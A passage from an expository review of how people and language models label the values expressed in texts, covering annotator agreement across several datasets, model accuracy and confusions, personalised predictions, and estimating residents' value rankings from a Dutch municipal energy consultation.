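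Liscio and colleagues think agreement was low on all the lists because the task is difficult, especially for untrained workers. Two larger datasets give some idea of what more careful procedures can achieve.

### Asking about one value at a time

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large dataset of values behind arguments. The paper combined four existing survey lists into one of 54 values, such as "have good health" and "be polite". It grouped these into 20 categories, made up of Schwartz's 19 narrower values and an added one for objectivity. The dataset has 5,270 arguments, each with a conclusion, a stance for or against it and a premise. Of these, 5,020 came from a US dataset and 250 from African, Chinese and Indian sources.

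Workers read an argument and imagined someone making it. For each of 54 values, they then answered yes or no to whether that person, if asked why that was good, might reply with the value, for example that it is good to have good health or to be polite. The instructions described one to five values as typical and advised against choosing more than ten. Three workers labelled each argument, which gives about 850,000 judgements. They took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per question.

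One argument, which supports austerity because it will help to reduce the country's deficit, has the final labels "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible". Kiesel and colleagues combined three workers' answers into final labels using MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each worker is and gives the more reliable ones greater weight. They also reviewed the 48 arguments to which MACE had assigned more than ten values and cut the number of values for each to between five and seven.

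Agreement averaged 0.49 across the values, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is much like kappa but also works when different people label different texts. Kiesel and colleagues say workers disagreed mostly because they had to consider 54 values at once and sometimes confused them despite the descriptions.

Still, 0.49 is far above the poor agreement that Liscio and colleagues got with only ten general values, so a long list doesn't rule out moderate agreement. The separate questions may have helped, since nobody could skip a value without answering. The workers also had more practice. Kiesel and colleagues first limited everyone to three tasks, checked the results by hand and then chose 27 people to do most of the work. Each of them labelled several hundred arguments. The texts were easier too, as each premise came with a stated conclusion and most were originally in English, whereas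 the Dutch opinions were machine translated.

Workers judged whether a value "might" justify an argument. A value can do so even if the writer never thought of it, so the labels identify values that fit the argument, not necessarily those that motivated the writer. All the workers were in the United States, and Kiesel and colleagues warn that American readers may misinterpret the values implied in arguments from elsewhere.

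### When the rules are unclear

Annotators can agree poorly when they have no detailed rules. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* reports a smaller test in which colleagues on a research project labelled extracts from parliamentary speeches about AI, using a list of 67 values. They could choose up to three values, "none", or a note that they needed more context. Two of the language sets, Finnish and Slovenian, had 20 speeches each and more than one annotator. Agreement was poor on every measure except for one measure on the Finnish set, which showed fair agreement.

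Pretnar Žagar attributes the disagreement between annotators to the long list of values, the overlap between values such as compassion and empathy, and differences in how people understood the task. One annotator abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. The annotators also disagreed about whose values to label. In one speech, the British politician Kemi Badenoch describes colleagues who see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, and asks them to think of people like her who hate driving. An annotator could label her values, perhaps efficiency and convenience, or those of the colleagues she disagrees with, perhaps autonomy. It was also unclear whether to count a value that a speaker mentions only to say that nobody is upholding it.

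With so few speeches, the scores are not very informative. But the list was only somewhat longer than that of Kiesel and colleagues, and although the annotators were project members rather than anonymous workers, their familiarity with the project evidently didn't make up for unclear rules.

### Experts, guidelines and curation

The largest attempt to settle such questions in advance is the dataset of political texts in *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It contains 2,648 texts in nine languages, made up of 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos, with 74,231 sentences in total. The 66 annotators all had research experience with values, and they labelled the texts using Schwartz's 19 narrower values.

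To train, annotators studied a guide, practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty and then all labelled the same speech so that each language group could compare its results. During the project, the group leaders met weekly to discuss difficult cases and added their decisions to the guide.

The guide answers several of the questions on which Pretnar Žagar's colleagues disagreed. Annotators highlight the passage that expresses a value and label what the text conveys, without guessing at the author's intentions. If several values seem possible, they choose the one the text expresses most directly, though they may add others that are clearly present. They also mark whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. For example, they label a warning that a policy threatens public safety as "security" and mark it "constrained".

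Even so, alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values, almost the same as the crowd workers' 0.49 on the arguments. It rose to 0.546 when Scharfbillig and colleagues merged the labels into Schwartz's ten values. All three figures are below 0.667, a common threshold for acceptable agreement.

| Study | List | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liscio and colleagues | 9 to 14 context-specific values | 52 crowd workers | Kappa fair for many values, substantial for some |
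| Liscio and colleagues | Schwartz's 10 values | 20 crowd workers | Kappa poor on average |
| Kiesel and colleagues | 54 general values | Mainly 27 selected crowd workers | Alpha 0.49 |
| Pretnar Žagar | 67 values, many related to AI | Project colleagues | Poor on all measures but one |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | Schwartz's 19 values | 66 trained experts | Alpha 0.486 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | The same labels merged into 10 values | 66 trained experts | Alpha 0.546 |

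The last two rows give the clearest evidence of how the length of a general list affects agreement, because both use the same people and texts. Merging neighbouring values raised alpha by only 0.06, so most of the disagreement was between more distant values, rather than close neighbours such as personal and societal security. For example, two experts labelled overlapping passages about finding more qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One chose universalism and the other societal security, which remain separate on the shorter list.

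Comparing the experts with the crowd workers is harder. News articles are longer and less direct than one-sentence arguments, which should lower the experts' agreement. But Scharfbillig and colleagues compared only passages that two experts had both highlighted, with at least half of the words in common, so their figure leaves out disagreements where one expert saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none. The Axies experiment did count a worker's decision not to apply a value. The experts' alpha therefore mostly measures whether two experts who both noticed a value in a passage gave it the same name.

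There is little direct evidence that training helped. Nobody measured the experts' agreement before training, and Scharfbillig and colleagues report that agreement stayed fairly stable within each language group throughout the project, despite the weekly meetings and the growing guide. They also cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was only about 0.1 higher than non-experts'. Training may have made the labels more faithful to Schwartz's theory without making them much more consistent, since people can agree on a wrong reading.

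Differences between the language groups were larger than any of these effects. For the ten values, alpha was 0.696 in the Greek group and 0.685 in the French, but only 0.367 in the German, although all three used the same guide. The Dutch group had four annotators, nearly as many as the Greek group's five, but its alpha was only 0.411, so group size doesn't explain the differences. Some teams may have developed stronger shared habits, in which case their high agreement would not mean that other teams read texts the same way. To look for such differences, the group leaders compared similar passages across languages in English translation and reviewed the ones with different labels.

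After the annotators finished, 21 curators resolved their disagreements. The system automatically accepted a label if two annotators chose the same passage, value and degree of attainment. For the rest, a curator consulted the guide and earlier decisions, then picked a label, adjusted the passage or deleted the annotation. This produced a single set of labels that a model can learn from, with at most one value in most sentences. But Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement before this step, so the figures don't measure whether two curators would settle the same dispute the same way. Twelve percent of the texts had only one annotator, so curators had no disagreements to notice in them.

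### Disagreement as information

Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that some disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the texts and should not count simply as error. They also checked whether annotators tended to find their own values in the texts, and found only weak, unsystematic associations. Projection therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, at least among experts.

Labels that are unreliable for single sentences can still be useful when averaged over many. Scharfbillig and colleagues averaged values across families of parties and found that, as expected, ecological parties stood out for concern for nature and conservative parties for tradition. Those labels came from a model trained on the dataset, so the result tests the experts' labels only indirectly. It also comes from long party manifestos, whereas the average citizen in a consultation writes far less.

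If readers differ for good reasons, using a majority vote or a curator to choose the labels discards legitimate readings. An alternative is to keep each reader's labels separate, as researchers did in 2025 when they fitted models to individual readers of social media posts. But the writer's own reading matters most for a system that should act on the writer's values, and the researchers in these four studies did not ask the writers whether the labels were right.

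## How language models label text with values

Having people label every opinion in a corpus as large as the Dutch Covid-19 consultation would cost too much for most purposes, so researchers have tried to automate the labeling. They usually score a program by comparing its labels with people's, so a low score can reflect disagreement among the human labelers as well as the program's mistakes.

### From word lists to prompts

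In the oldest method, researchers compile a dictionary of words for each value, and a program measures how often those words occur in a text. This is inexpensive and easy to check, but it mostly finds values the writer states outright, such as freedom in the Reddit comment about the London protest, and would probably miss the comment's implied concern for health. Word vectors later helped somewhat by letting programs also count words similar to the listed ones.

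Trained classifiers came next. People label many texts, and training adjusts a language model until its output resembles their labels. Many of these classifiers are encoders such as BERT, which are fairly small language models that turn text into numbers and don't write replies. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) note in *Taking a SEAT* that most teams in two public value-labelling competitions, in 2023 and 2024, trained their models on labelled data.

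A large language model can also label text from a prompt alone. The prompt contains the text and a list of values, often with a one-line definition of each. Researchers call this zero-shot labelling if the prompt has no worked examples, and few-shot labelling if it has some. Prompting suits a municipality that has just collected its residents' opinions on energy and has nobody to label thousands of them as training data.

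### Subjects a classifier has not seen

A classifier learns how people express values on the subjects in its training data, but people may express values differently on other subjects. Liscio, Araque and colleagues, in *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023), expect tweets about protests in Iran, for example, to use quite different moral language from tweets against abortion. Huang, Wormley and Cohen, in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022), point out that researchers usually train classifiers on existing social movements and then apply them to new ones without allowing for such differences. They propose adapting a classifier to a new movement by giving the training examples different weights.

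In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (2022), Liscio, Dondera and colleagues tested the language model BERT on seven subjects. The labels came from Moral Foundations Theory, a list of moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. A classifier first trained on other subjects did well on a new one even with few labelled examples, and it confused the new subject's rarer values less. But training on the new subject made it worse at the old ones, even with only a small part of the new data. Because of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, a single classifier updated after each consultation might no longer work on the earlier ones.

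For most of the classifier's errors, at least one annotator had chosen the same label, but a majority vote had removed it from the reference set. Some of these errors were therefore readings that a minority of annotators shared.

Context-specific lists of values make the problem harder, because a new subject brings new values as well as new language. A classifier trained to find "landscape preservation" has no relevant value to label in a debate about lockdowns. With a prompted model, researchers only have to replace the list in the prompt.

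### Small trained models against large prompted ones

This flexibility comes with lower accuracy, at least for the models that *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared. Yeste and Rosso used the English versions of the political texts that experts had labelled for Scharfbillig and colleagues. They trained DeBERTa encoders on about 60% of the sentences and prompted three much larger models without examples. The table shows the average F1 over Schwartz's 19 values on the 14,569 test sentences.

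| Model | Sentence alone | With the document | With the document and notes on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (184 million parameters), trained | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion), prompted | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion), prompted | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion), prompted | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

The surrounding document helped the encoder, which could learn during training how to use it, but tended to interfere with the prompted models' labeling. Those models did best with notes and a shorter text, but still scored only 0.241.

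The notes came from a set of 58 short texts with definitions, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values. For each input, a program added the two notes closest to it in meaning. This improved the average score of every model. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two notes with random ones from the same set. The encoder kept nearly all of its gain, so it had mainly benefited from having descriptions of the values in its input during training. Gemma lost most or all of its gain. Its prompt already contained a definition of every value, and only notes chosen for the sentence reliably helped.

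Notes can help a model label one sentence and mislead it on another. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. The encoder labelled this as caring when it saw only the sentence, but gave the experts' label, societal security, when it also had the document and two notes about societal security. In the same article, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The experts labelled this as conformity to rules. The encoder found that label without notes, but added societal security when it had them.

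The encoder had an advantage because the same experts labelled its training and test sentences, so it could learn their labelling habits as well as the values. Those habits vary a lot. According to *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), the teams behind these labels found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. Yeste and Rosso treat their scores for the prompted models as a lower bound, because they did not try giving the models examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Every model did poorly on humility, independent thought and interpersonal conformity, with F1 scores below 0.18 in all conditions.

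### Comparing a model with 1,079 readers

A single set of reference labels can't show whether a model disagrees with everyone or only with some people. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with individual readers. The researchers recruited 281 US users of X, who installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their feeds. They removed posts that were private, unsafe for work or hard to understand, then had GPT-4o roughly score the rest for Schwartz's 19 values so that they could include enough posts that might express the rarer values.

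Then 1,079 other participants each rated 30 posts, after completing a short training and a test on four posts. They scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, starting with broad groups of values and going on to the narrower values only in the groups they thought the post expressed. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, where an annotation is one participant's scores for one post.

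For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared a reader's scores for the 19 values with another set of scores, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| What they compared with a reader's scores | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, fitted to the reader | 0.334 |

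Without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), GPT-4o agreed with readers even less than they agreed with one another. To fine-tune it, the researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which readers agreed most, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce those posts' average scores. The fine-tuned model agreed with a reader about as well as the average score from eight or more other readers did.

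It also came closer to the readers' average scores than individual readers did, with a mean absolute error of 0.76 points compared with 1.11. The difference was large for humility (0.97 against 1.62) and almost zero for personal security (0.40 against 0.41). Readers generally gave personal security very low scores, so a model that always answered zero would also have had a small error there.

### Fitting a model to each reader

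The fine-tuned model gives a post the same value scores for every reader. One post in the study said that not every disability is visible. All its readers thought it expressed strong concern for other people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility. A single humility score will be wrong for some of them, however good the model is.

To adapt the scores, Epstein and colleagues asked each reader 25 calibration questions of the form "To what extent does this post reflect" a given value. They chose the questions using a pre-study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which made 570 combinations of a post and a value. They converted each rating to its distance above or below the average for that combination, then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. One pattern might be that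 the people who see tradition in one post also see caring in another. For each of the 25 largest patterns, the researchers turned the combination that stood out most into a question.

The 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation in the pre-study. That share is high partly because 51 people can produce at most 50 patterns, and the largest 25 would account for more than half of the variation even if everyone had answered at random.

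The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 500), for each of the 19 values. Each forest uses the fine-tuned model's scores for a post and a reader's answers to the calibration questions to predict the score that reader would give. The most important input was usually the fine-tuned model's score for the same value, so the forests mostly adjusted the consensus score. They adjusted the humility score most, although none of the 25 calibration questions is about humility. If those adjustments reflect differences between readers, they must come from the answers about other values.

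Fitting the model to readers raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, but some of this increase may come from corrections that apply to everyone, since the forests were trained on 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model on only 600. One could check this by giving the forests another person's calibration answers and measuring how far the correlation falls. The researchers also trained the forests on the test readers' ratings of other posts, so the study doesn't show how well 25 calibration answers would work for a new reader.

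### Why the correlations are so low

Epstein and colleagues call their measure, a rank correlation, extremely conservative. Most of a reader's 19 scores for a post are zero, so a small change in one score can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two readers each give one value a 1 and the rest zeros, but choose different values, they agree on 17 of the 19 scores, yet their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. If neither reader finds any value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined because there is no order to compare, and the researchers leave that case out. Because the measure is so conservative, the researchers advise using the numbers only to compare methods.

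Even those comparisons need care, because a random forest normally predicts decimals, which rarely tie. Suppose again that a reader gives a 1 to one value and 0 to the rest. Another reader scores 1 for choosing the same value and −0.06 for choosing a different one. A forest whose predictions don't tie scores 0.39 if it ranks the right value first, and still scores 0.34 if it ranks it second. Over many posts, a cautious ranking can therefore score higher than a reader who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes completely wrong. The mean absolute error doesn't have this problem, but the researchers reported it only for the fine-tuned model.

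### Disagreement as error or as difference

There are two common ways to interpret disagreement between readers. Many researchers treat it as error and combine several people's labels to get closer to the correct one. Others, who call their approach perspectivism, hold that readers can legitimately see different values in the same text, so that a model should predict each person's reading. Both can be partly right, as one can see by splitting a reader's score for a post into three parts:

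score = shared reading + personal difference + slip

Readers share a reading of a text, but each has a personal difference from it. This difference is stable, so a reader would give a similar answer on another day, while a slip would not recur. Averaging many readers' answers removes the slips but also the personal differences.

The results of Epstein and colleagues contain evidence for all three parts. Readers agreed more with the average of the others than with one other reader, as one would expect if readers share a reading and averaging reduces the noise around it. The further gain from the calibration questions suggests that some differences are stable enough to predict. But the gain from a shared model was larger (0.165 to 0.294) than the gain from fitting it to readers (0.294 to 0.334). Researchers would have to show people the same posts again some weeks later to find out how much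 of the remaining disagreement comes from slips.

Readers' comments make some of the differences easy to understand. When a post warned of a solar storm, one reader called it a "great post to give others information", which suggests care for others, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights and the earth. Another post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader thought it was about thanking those who inspire us and another thought it was about the player's success, and neither misunderstood it.

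Some readers may also project their own values onto what they read. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security and independent thought, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. The experts who labelled political texts for Scharfbillig and colleagues showed only weak and unsystematic signs of this. In a consultation, projection could make a label reflect the reader's priorities instead of the citizen's. A model that has learned to imitate a particular reader would also reproduce that reader's projection.

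### Individual readings of the Dutch energy opinions

Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict how individuals interpret texts from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Five computer science students labelled 50 of the residents' motivations using the 20 value categories of Kiesel and colleagues. The students agreed on values about as much as expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014). The crowd workers agreed far more on the context-specific energy values, but the students were instructed to label from their own perspectives.

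The students also labelled each text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, which give the method its name, SEAT. The researchers then asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to predict which values a particular student had found in a text. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the text and the list of values. The other conditions added the student's SEAT labels for that text, and most also added the student's SEAT labels for 4, 9 or 14 similar texts.

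The average F1 rose from 0.217 in the baseline condition to 0.351 with all four kinds of label for ten texts, including the one whose values the model had to predict. Examples with only one kind of label generally helped little or not at all, and 15 texts worked slightly worse than ten, perhaps because the additional texts were less similar. The best result for any student was 0.444, for the one who knew most about value theory, while another student's best was 0.302. Dobrinoiu and colleagues worry that personalised systems could serve people with more systematic habits better than others.

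The improvement may come from a better description of the text, which a student provides by marking its argument and topic, rather than from modelling the student. The student's topic label, with no other examples, raised the average F1 to 0.262, and students agreed more on topic than on any other dimension (kappa 0.514). The study doesn't test whether one student's SEAT labels would work equally well for predicting another student's values. If they did, the model would be using information about the text that anyone could supply.

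The method would also be awkward to use in a consultation. The system can predict which values a person sees in a text only after that person has labelled the text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, so it would be quicker to ask for the values directly. The calibration questions of Epstein and colleagues are more practical in this respect, since a reader answers them once and the system can then make predictions for any number of posts.

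### Clear texts and ordinary posts

Models look much better when researchers choose texts with a clear value. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took the texts from existing collections and kept only those for which two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, had chosen the same main value. The two models agreed on 14,516 of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, about a third, and the researchers then selected the highest-scoring ones. The test therefore leaves out the kind of text on which models disagree.

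Two people independently chose the main value of each text and agreed on 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.582). Across 20 models, the model's first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the label was among its top three choices 89.2% of the time. The two best models were recent open models, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (85.9%) and Qwen3.6 with 27 billion (80.6%).

Individual people matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time, less often than either of these models. The reference labels came from other models, so this doesn't show that the models understand values better than people do. The two people differed on 37.6% of the texts, so a model that gives each text a single label can match at most 81.2% of their individual judgements (62.4% plus half of 37.6%). The reference labels, at 78.1%, are already close to that limit.

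Most of the studies in this field used models such as GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced. The stronger models should make fewer plain mistakes, but if a model gives everyone the same label, that label can't match the views of two readers who disagree, however capable the model is.

Ordinary social media posts are harder to label. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) studied posts from VKontakte, the largest Russian social network. For each of the ten values, three experts read 200 posts and judged whether each post expressed it. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.301 and was only 0.093 for conformity. GPT-4 labelled the same posts five times, and its labels were much more consistent, with an average kappa of 0.649 between runs. This consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same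 mistake.

Three other experts, who could assign several values to a post, had a kappa of 0.60. That figure pools all the values, whereas the 0.301 is an average over them. The second group's average is about 0.49, which is still higher and seems to contradict the idea that separate questions about each value improve agreement. However, the two groups were different people labelling different posts, and the second group may have agreed more because they could compare related values before choosing. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.53 against this group's majority labels, or 0.64 when the researchers merged the ten values into Schwartz's four broad categories.

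In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), the same two researchers found that different language models interpret values differently, and that revising the prompt after studying a model's errors brings its labels closer to the experts'. They also used recurring errors to decide which labels an expert should check. A consultation could similarly have people review only the kinds of label that a model often gets wrong.

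### Which values models confuse

In the test by Chetvergov and colleagues, about half of the models' wrong first choices were neighbours of the reference value on Schwartz's circle. About a quarter would have been neighbours if each model had distributed its usual wrong answers at random. The models confused some pairs of values in both directions, but others mostly in one direction.

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often in the opposite direction |
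|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Stimulation and hedonism may be hard to separate, since exciting things are often pleasant. The one-way errors are more serious because they don't cancel out over many texts. When models mistake universalism for benevolence, they treat a demand for equal access for everyone as a wish to care for particular people. When they mistake conformity for security, they treat an argument for following the rules as one about the safety the rules provide. Someone using these labels to count values in a consultation would therefore undercount universalism and conformity.

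Models differed greatly in how often they made each error. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 made most of these errors relatively rarely. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. A list of one model's typical errors may therefore be of little use for correcting another model, even one from the same developer.

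Merging similar values removes only some of the errors, because in 55.5% of them the model chose a value from the wrong one of Schwartz's four broad groups. Together, the models used openness to change too often (35.0% of their labels instead of 30.1%) and conservation too rarely (26.9% instead of 29.9%). Milkova and Rudnev found the same tendency in GPT-4 with ordinary posts. When experts labeled a post as conservation or self-transcendence, GPT-4 chose openness to change instead in about 10% of cases. Errors in the opposite direction were rarer.

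Posts about health were a recurring example. When someone wrote that they really wanted to be healthy, the experts labelled the post with a conservation value, apparently because they assumed a fear of illness. GPT-4 seemed to interpret such posts as about fitness or self-improvement. Health has no clear place on Schwartz's circle, so neither reading is obviously wrong. But in a consultation on lockdowns, interpreting concern about health as a wish for safety could favour the opposite policy from interpreting it as a wish for self-improvement. With a context-specific list of values that includes health, a system doesn't have to choose between the two.

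### When a model finds no value

Models also differ in how often they find any value in a text. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), people from 14 countries read short plot summaries of novels and wrote down the moral of each story. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled the 588 morals with Schwartz's ten values, using the same prompt. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini.

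Both models received the same sentences, so most of this gap must come from how much evidence each requires to assign a value. A moral such as "Fate always finds you" doesn't clearly appeal to any of the ten values, but a lenient reader could find tradition or security in it. Nobody labelled the morals by hand, so the study can't show which model was closer to human judgement.

Wu and Piper report that the models agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no labels, but this figure isn't corrected for chance, and two models that both label most values as absent will often agree anyway. The order of the values was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.867 between the two models' value frequencies. A researcher could therefore use either model to find which values are common in a corpus, but should be wary of reporting what percentage of citizens expressed a value. The difference between the models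 also matters when a system has only one or two sentences from a person. The stricter model would often give the system no value to use, while the more lenient one might give it a value that the writer never had in mind.

Trained classifiers usually produce a score for each value, and researchers choose the threshold above which the value counts as present. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* describes two common ways to set this threshold. One maximises a measure such as F1, and the other matches the share of positive labels to the share in the human-labelled data. A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no such threshold, but researchers can get a similar effect by asking it repeatedly. Milkova and Rudnev compared GPT-4's five answers per post with the majority of their first group of experts.

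| Times GPT-4 had to find the value | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| All 5 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Even when GPT-4 found a value all five times, most of the experts disagreed with it in about 40% of cases. The researchers suspect that some of these extra labels were values close to the one the expert had in mind. To keep the uncertainty in the training data for their own encoder, they labelled a value 1.0 if GPT-4 found it four or five times, 0.6 if it found it three times, and 0 otherwise. The best encoder reached an F1 of 0.71 on new posts, but GPT-4 had labelled those posts too, so the score mainly measures how well a small model can reproduce GPT-4's labels.

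### Whether the text supports the value

A label that shows only that a value is present can mislead a system that has to act on it. "We have sacrificed enough for safety" is about safety, but the writer wants less weight on it. ValueJudge, a tool from *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), therefore works in two stages. GPT-4.1-mini first identifies which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a text. GPT-4.1 then gives each of them a stance: +1 if the text encourages acting on the value, −1 if it discourages this, and 0 if it discusses the value neutrally. Ideally, ValueJudge would label the sentence about safety with the value security and a stance of −1.

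Scharfbillig and colleagues label values as attained or constrained, which is different from whether the writer supports or opposes them. A writer who complains that a policy threatens public safety describes security as constrained but still supports it. A system that treated "constrained" as opposition would wrongly conclude that the writer opposes security.

On 240 examples, ValueJudge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62. Two people agreed better with each other, at 0.748 on whether a value was present and 0.808 when they also judged the stance. The tool comes fairly close to a human annotator, but Rakshit and colleagues built it to examine advice written by language models, which may be easier to label than what citizens write. In Wu and Piper's study, GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the morals written by people, compared with only 2.6% of those written by models.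 ValueJudge could therefore do noticeably worse on the short motivations in a consultation.

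## Estimating a person's value ranking from choices and reasons

Value labels don't show how a person ranks the values, and choices alone don't determine the ranking. Someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. People can rank values directly in questionnaires, but Liscio and colleagues point out in their framework for value inference that the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical.

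In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to get around these problems by combining people's choices in a consultation with the reasons they wrote down. The methods first appeared in a conference paper by Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*. They produce a ranking of five values for each person, possibly with ties. The researchers accept that some people may find two values impossible to compare, but they still give every pair an order or a tie because gaps would make it hard to combine many people's rankings fairly.

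### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in the northern Netherlands, wanted residents to help shape its energy policy, partly because the public had resisted earlier sustainable energy projects. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a PVE that asked what they found important for future decisions on energy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, which 45 citizens had helped to develop. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes the options in more detail.

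| Option | What it involves | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | The municipality keeps control and divides costs and benefits between towns and villages | 29.05 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | Neighbourhoods and villages co-own local installations | 21.72 |
| 3. The market decides | Companies choose the locations and the technology | 9.39 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | Large wind and solar parks in some places protect the landscape in others | 15.01 |
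| 5. Storage | The region becomes the "battery of the Netherlands" | 12.96 |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier | The region generates energy for the rest of the country | 4.71 |

The averages add up to about 93 instead of 100, and Liscio and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Participants could write a motivation for each option they gave points to. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one, for a total of 3,229 motivations. The other 500, more than a third of the participants, gave only points, so any method that depends on motivations cannot be used for them.

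The points may also be a rough measure of what people wanted. One participant told the organisers that distributing points was probably difficult for many people and that a more intuitive questionnaire would have been better. Itten and Mouter classify 62% of participants as highly educated, compared with 26% of the municipality's residents.

### Where the five values came from

This consultation also supplied the energy corpus for Axies, but this study's value list did not come from Axies. Kaptein (2020), in *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining*, describes how four annotators made the list by hand. They read motivations without a fixed list and wrote down any value they noticed, or any keyword closely related to one. This produced 589 labels, of which 121 occurred at least three times. The annotators grouped these into 17 values, drawing on existing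 frameworks such as Schwartz's, and later added one they had missed. Kaptein concedes that one of the 18, which covers opinions for and against the market, isn't really a value and says they included it because it was so common.

The annotators agreed moderately on the labels, with an average kappa of 0.42. They agreed best on knowledge (0.73) and fairly well on leadership (0.58). Labelling was slow, taking about five hours per 100 participants, or roughly 65 hours for one annotator to cover everyone.

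Kaptein also tried an early version of the Axies program on the same motivations. He found 15 of the 18 values in about an hour, whereas listing them by hand had taken four to eight hours. But he had helped make that list and knew which values to expect, so a newcomer might not do as well.

Liscio and colleagues used five values in their experiments, each with at least 250 labels: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They left out thirteen others, which together account for slightly more than half of all labels. Leadership here means that somebody, often the municipality, takes charge of the energy system. Self-determination means that residents can make their own decisions about renewable energy and carry them out.

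### The value-option matrix

To estimate a person's values from their choices, a program needs data on which values support which options. Liscio and colleagues record this in a value-option matrix, a table of ones and zeros. The entry for a value and an option is one if at least 20 of the motivations for that option are labeled with that value, and zero otherwise. The table below shows each entry with the number of labels in brackets.

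| Value | 1. Municipality | 2. Residents | 3. Market | 4. Large-scale | 5. Storage | 6. Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
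| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

The program then calculates a score for each value:

U = VO × C

VO is the matrix, C is the list of points a person gave to the six options, and U is the resulting list of five scores. A value's score is the total points the person gave to options that have a one for that value in the matrix.

Suppose a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness has a one for every option and scores 100. Cooperation has a one for options 1, 2, 3 and 6 and scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. In the same way, nature scores 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. Judging from the choices alone, this participant ranks cost-effectiveness first, followed by cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination.

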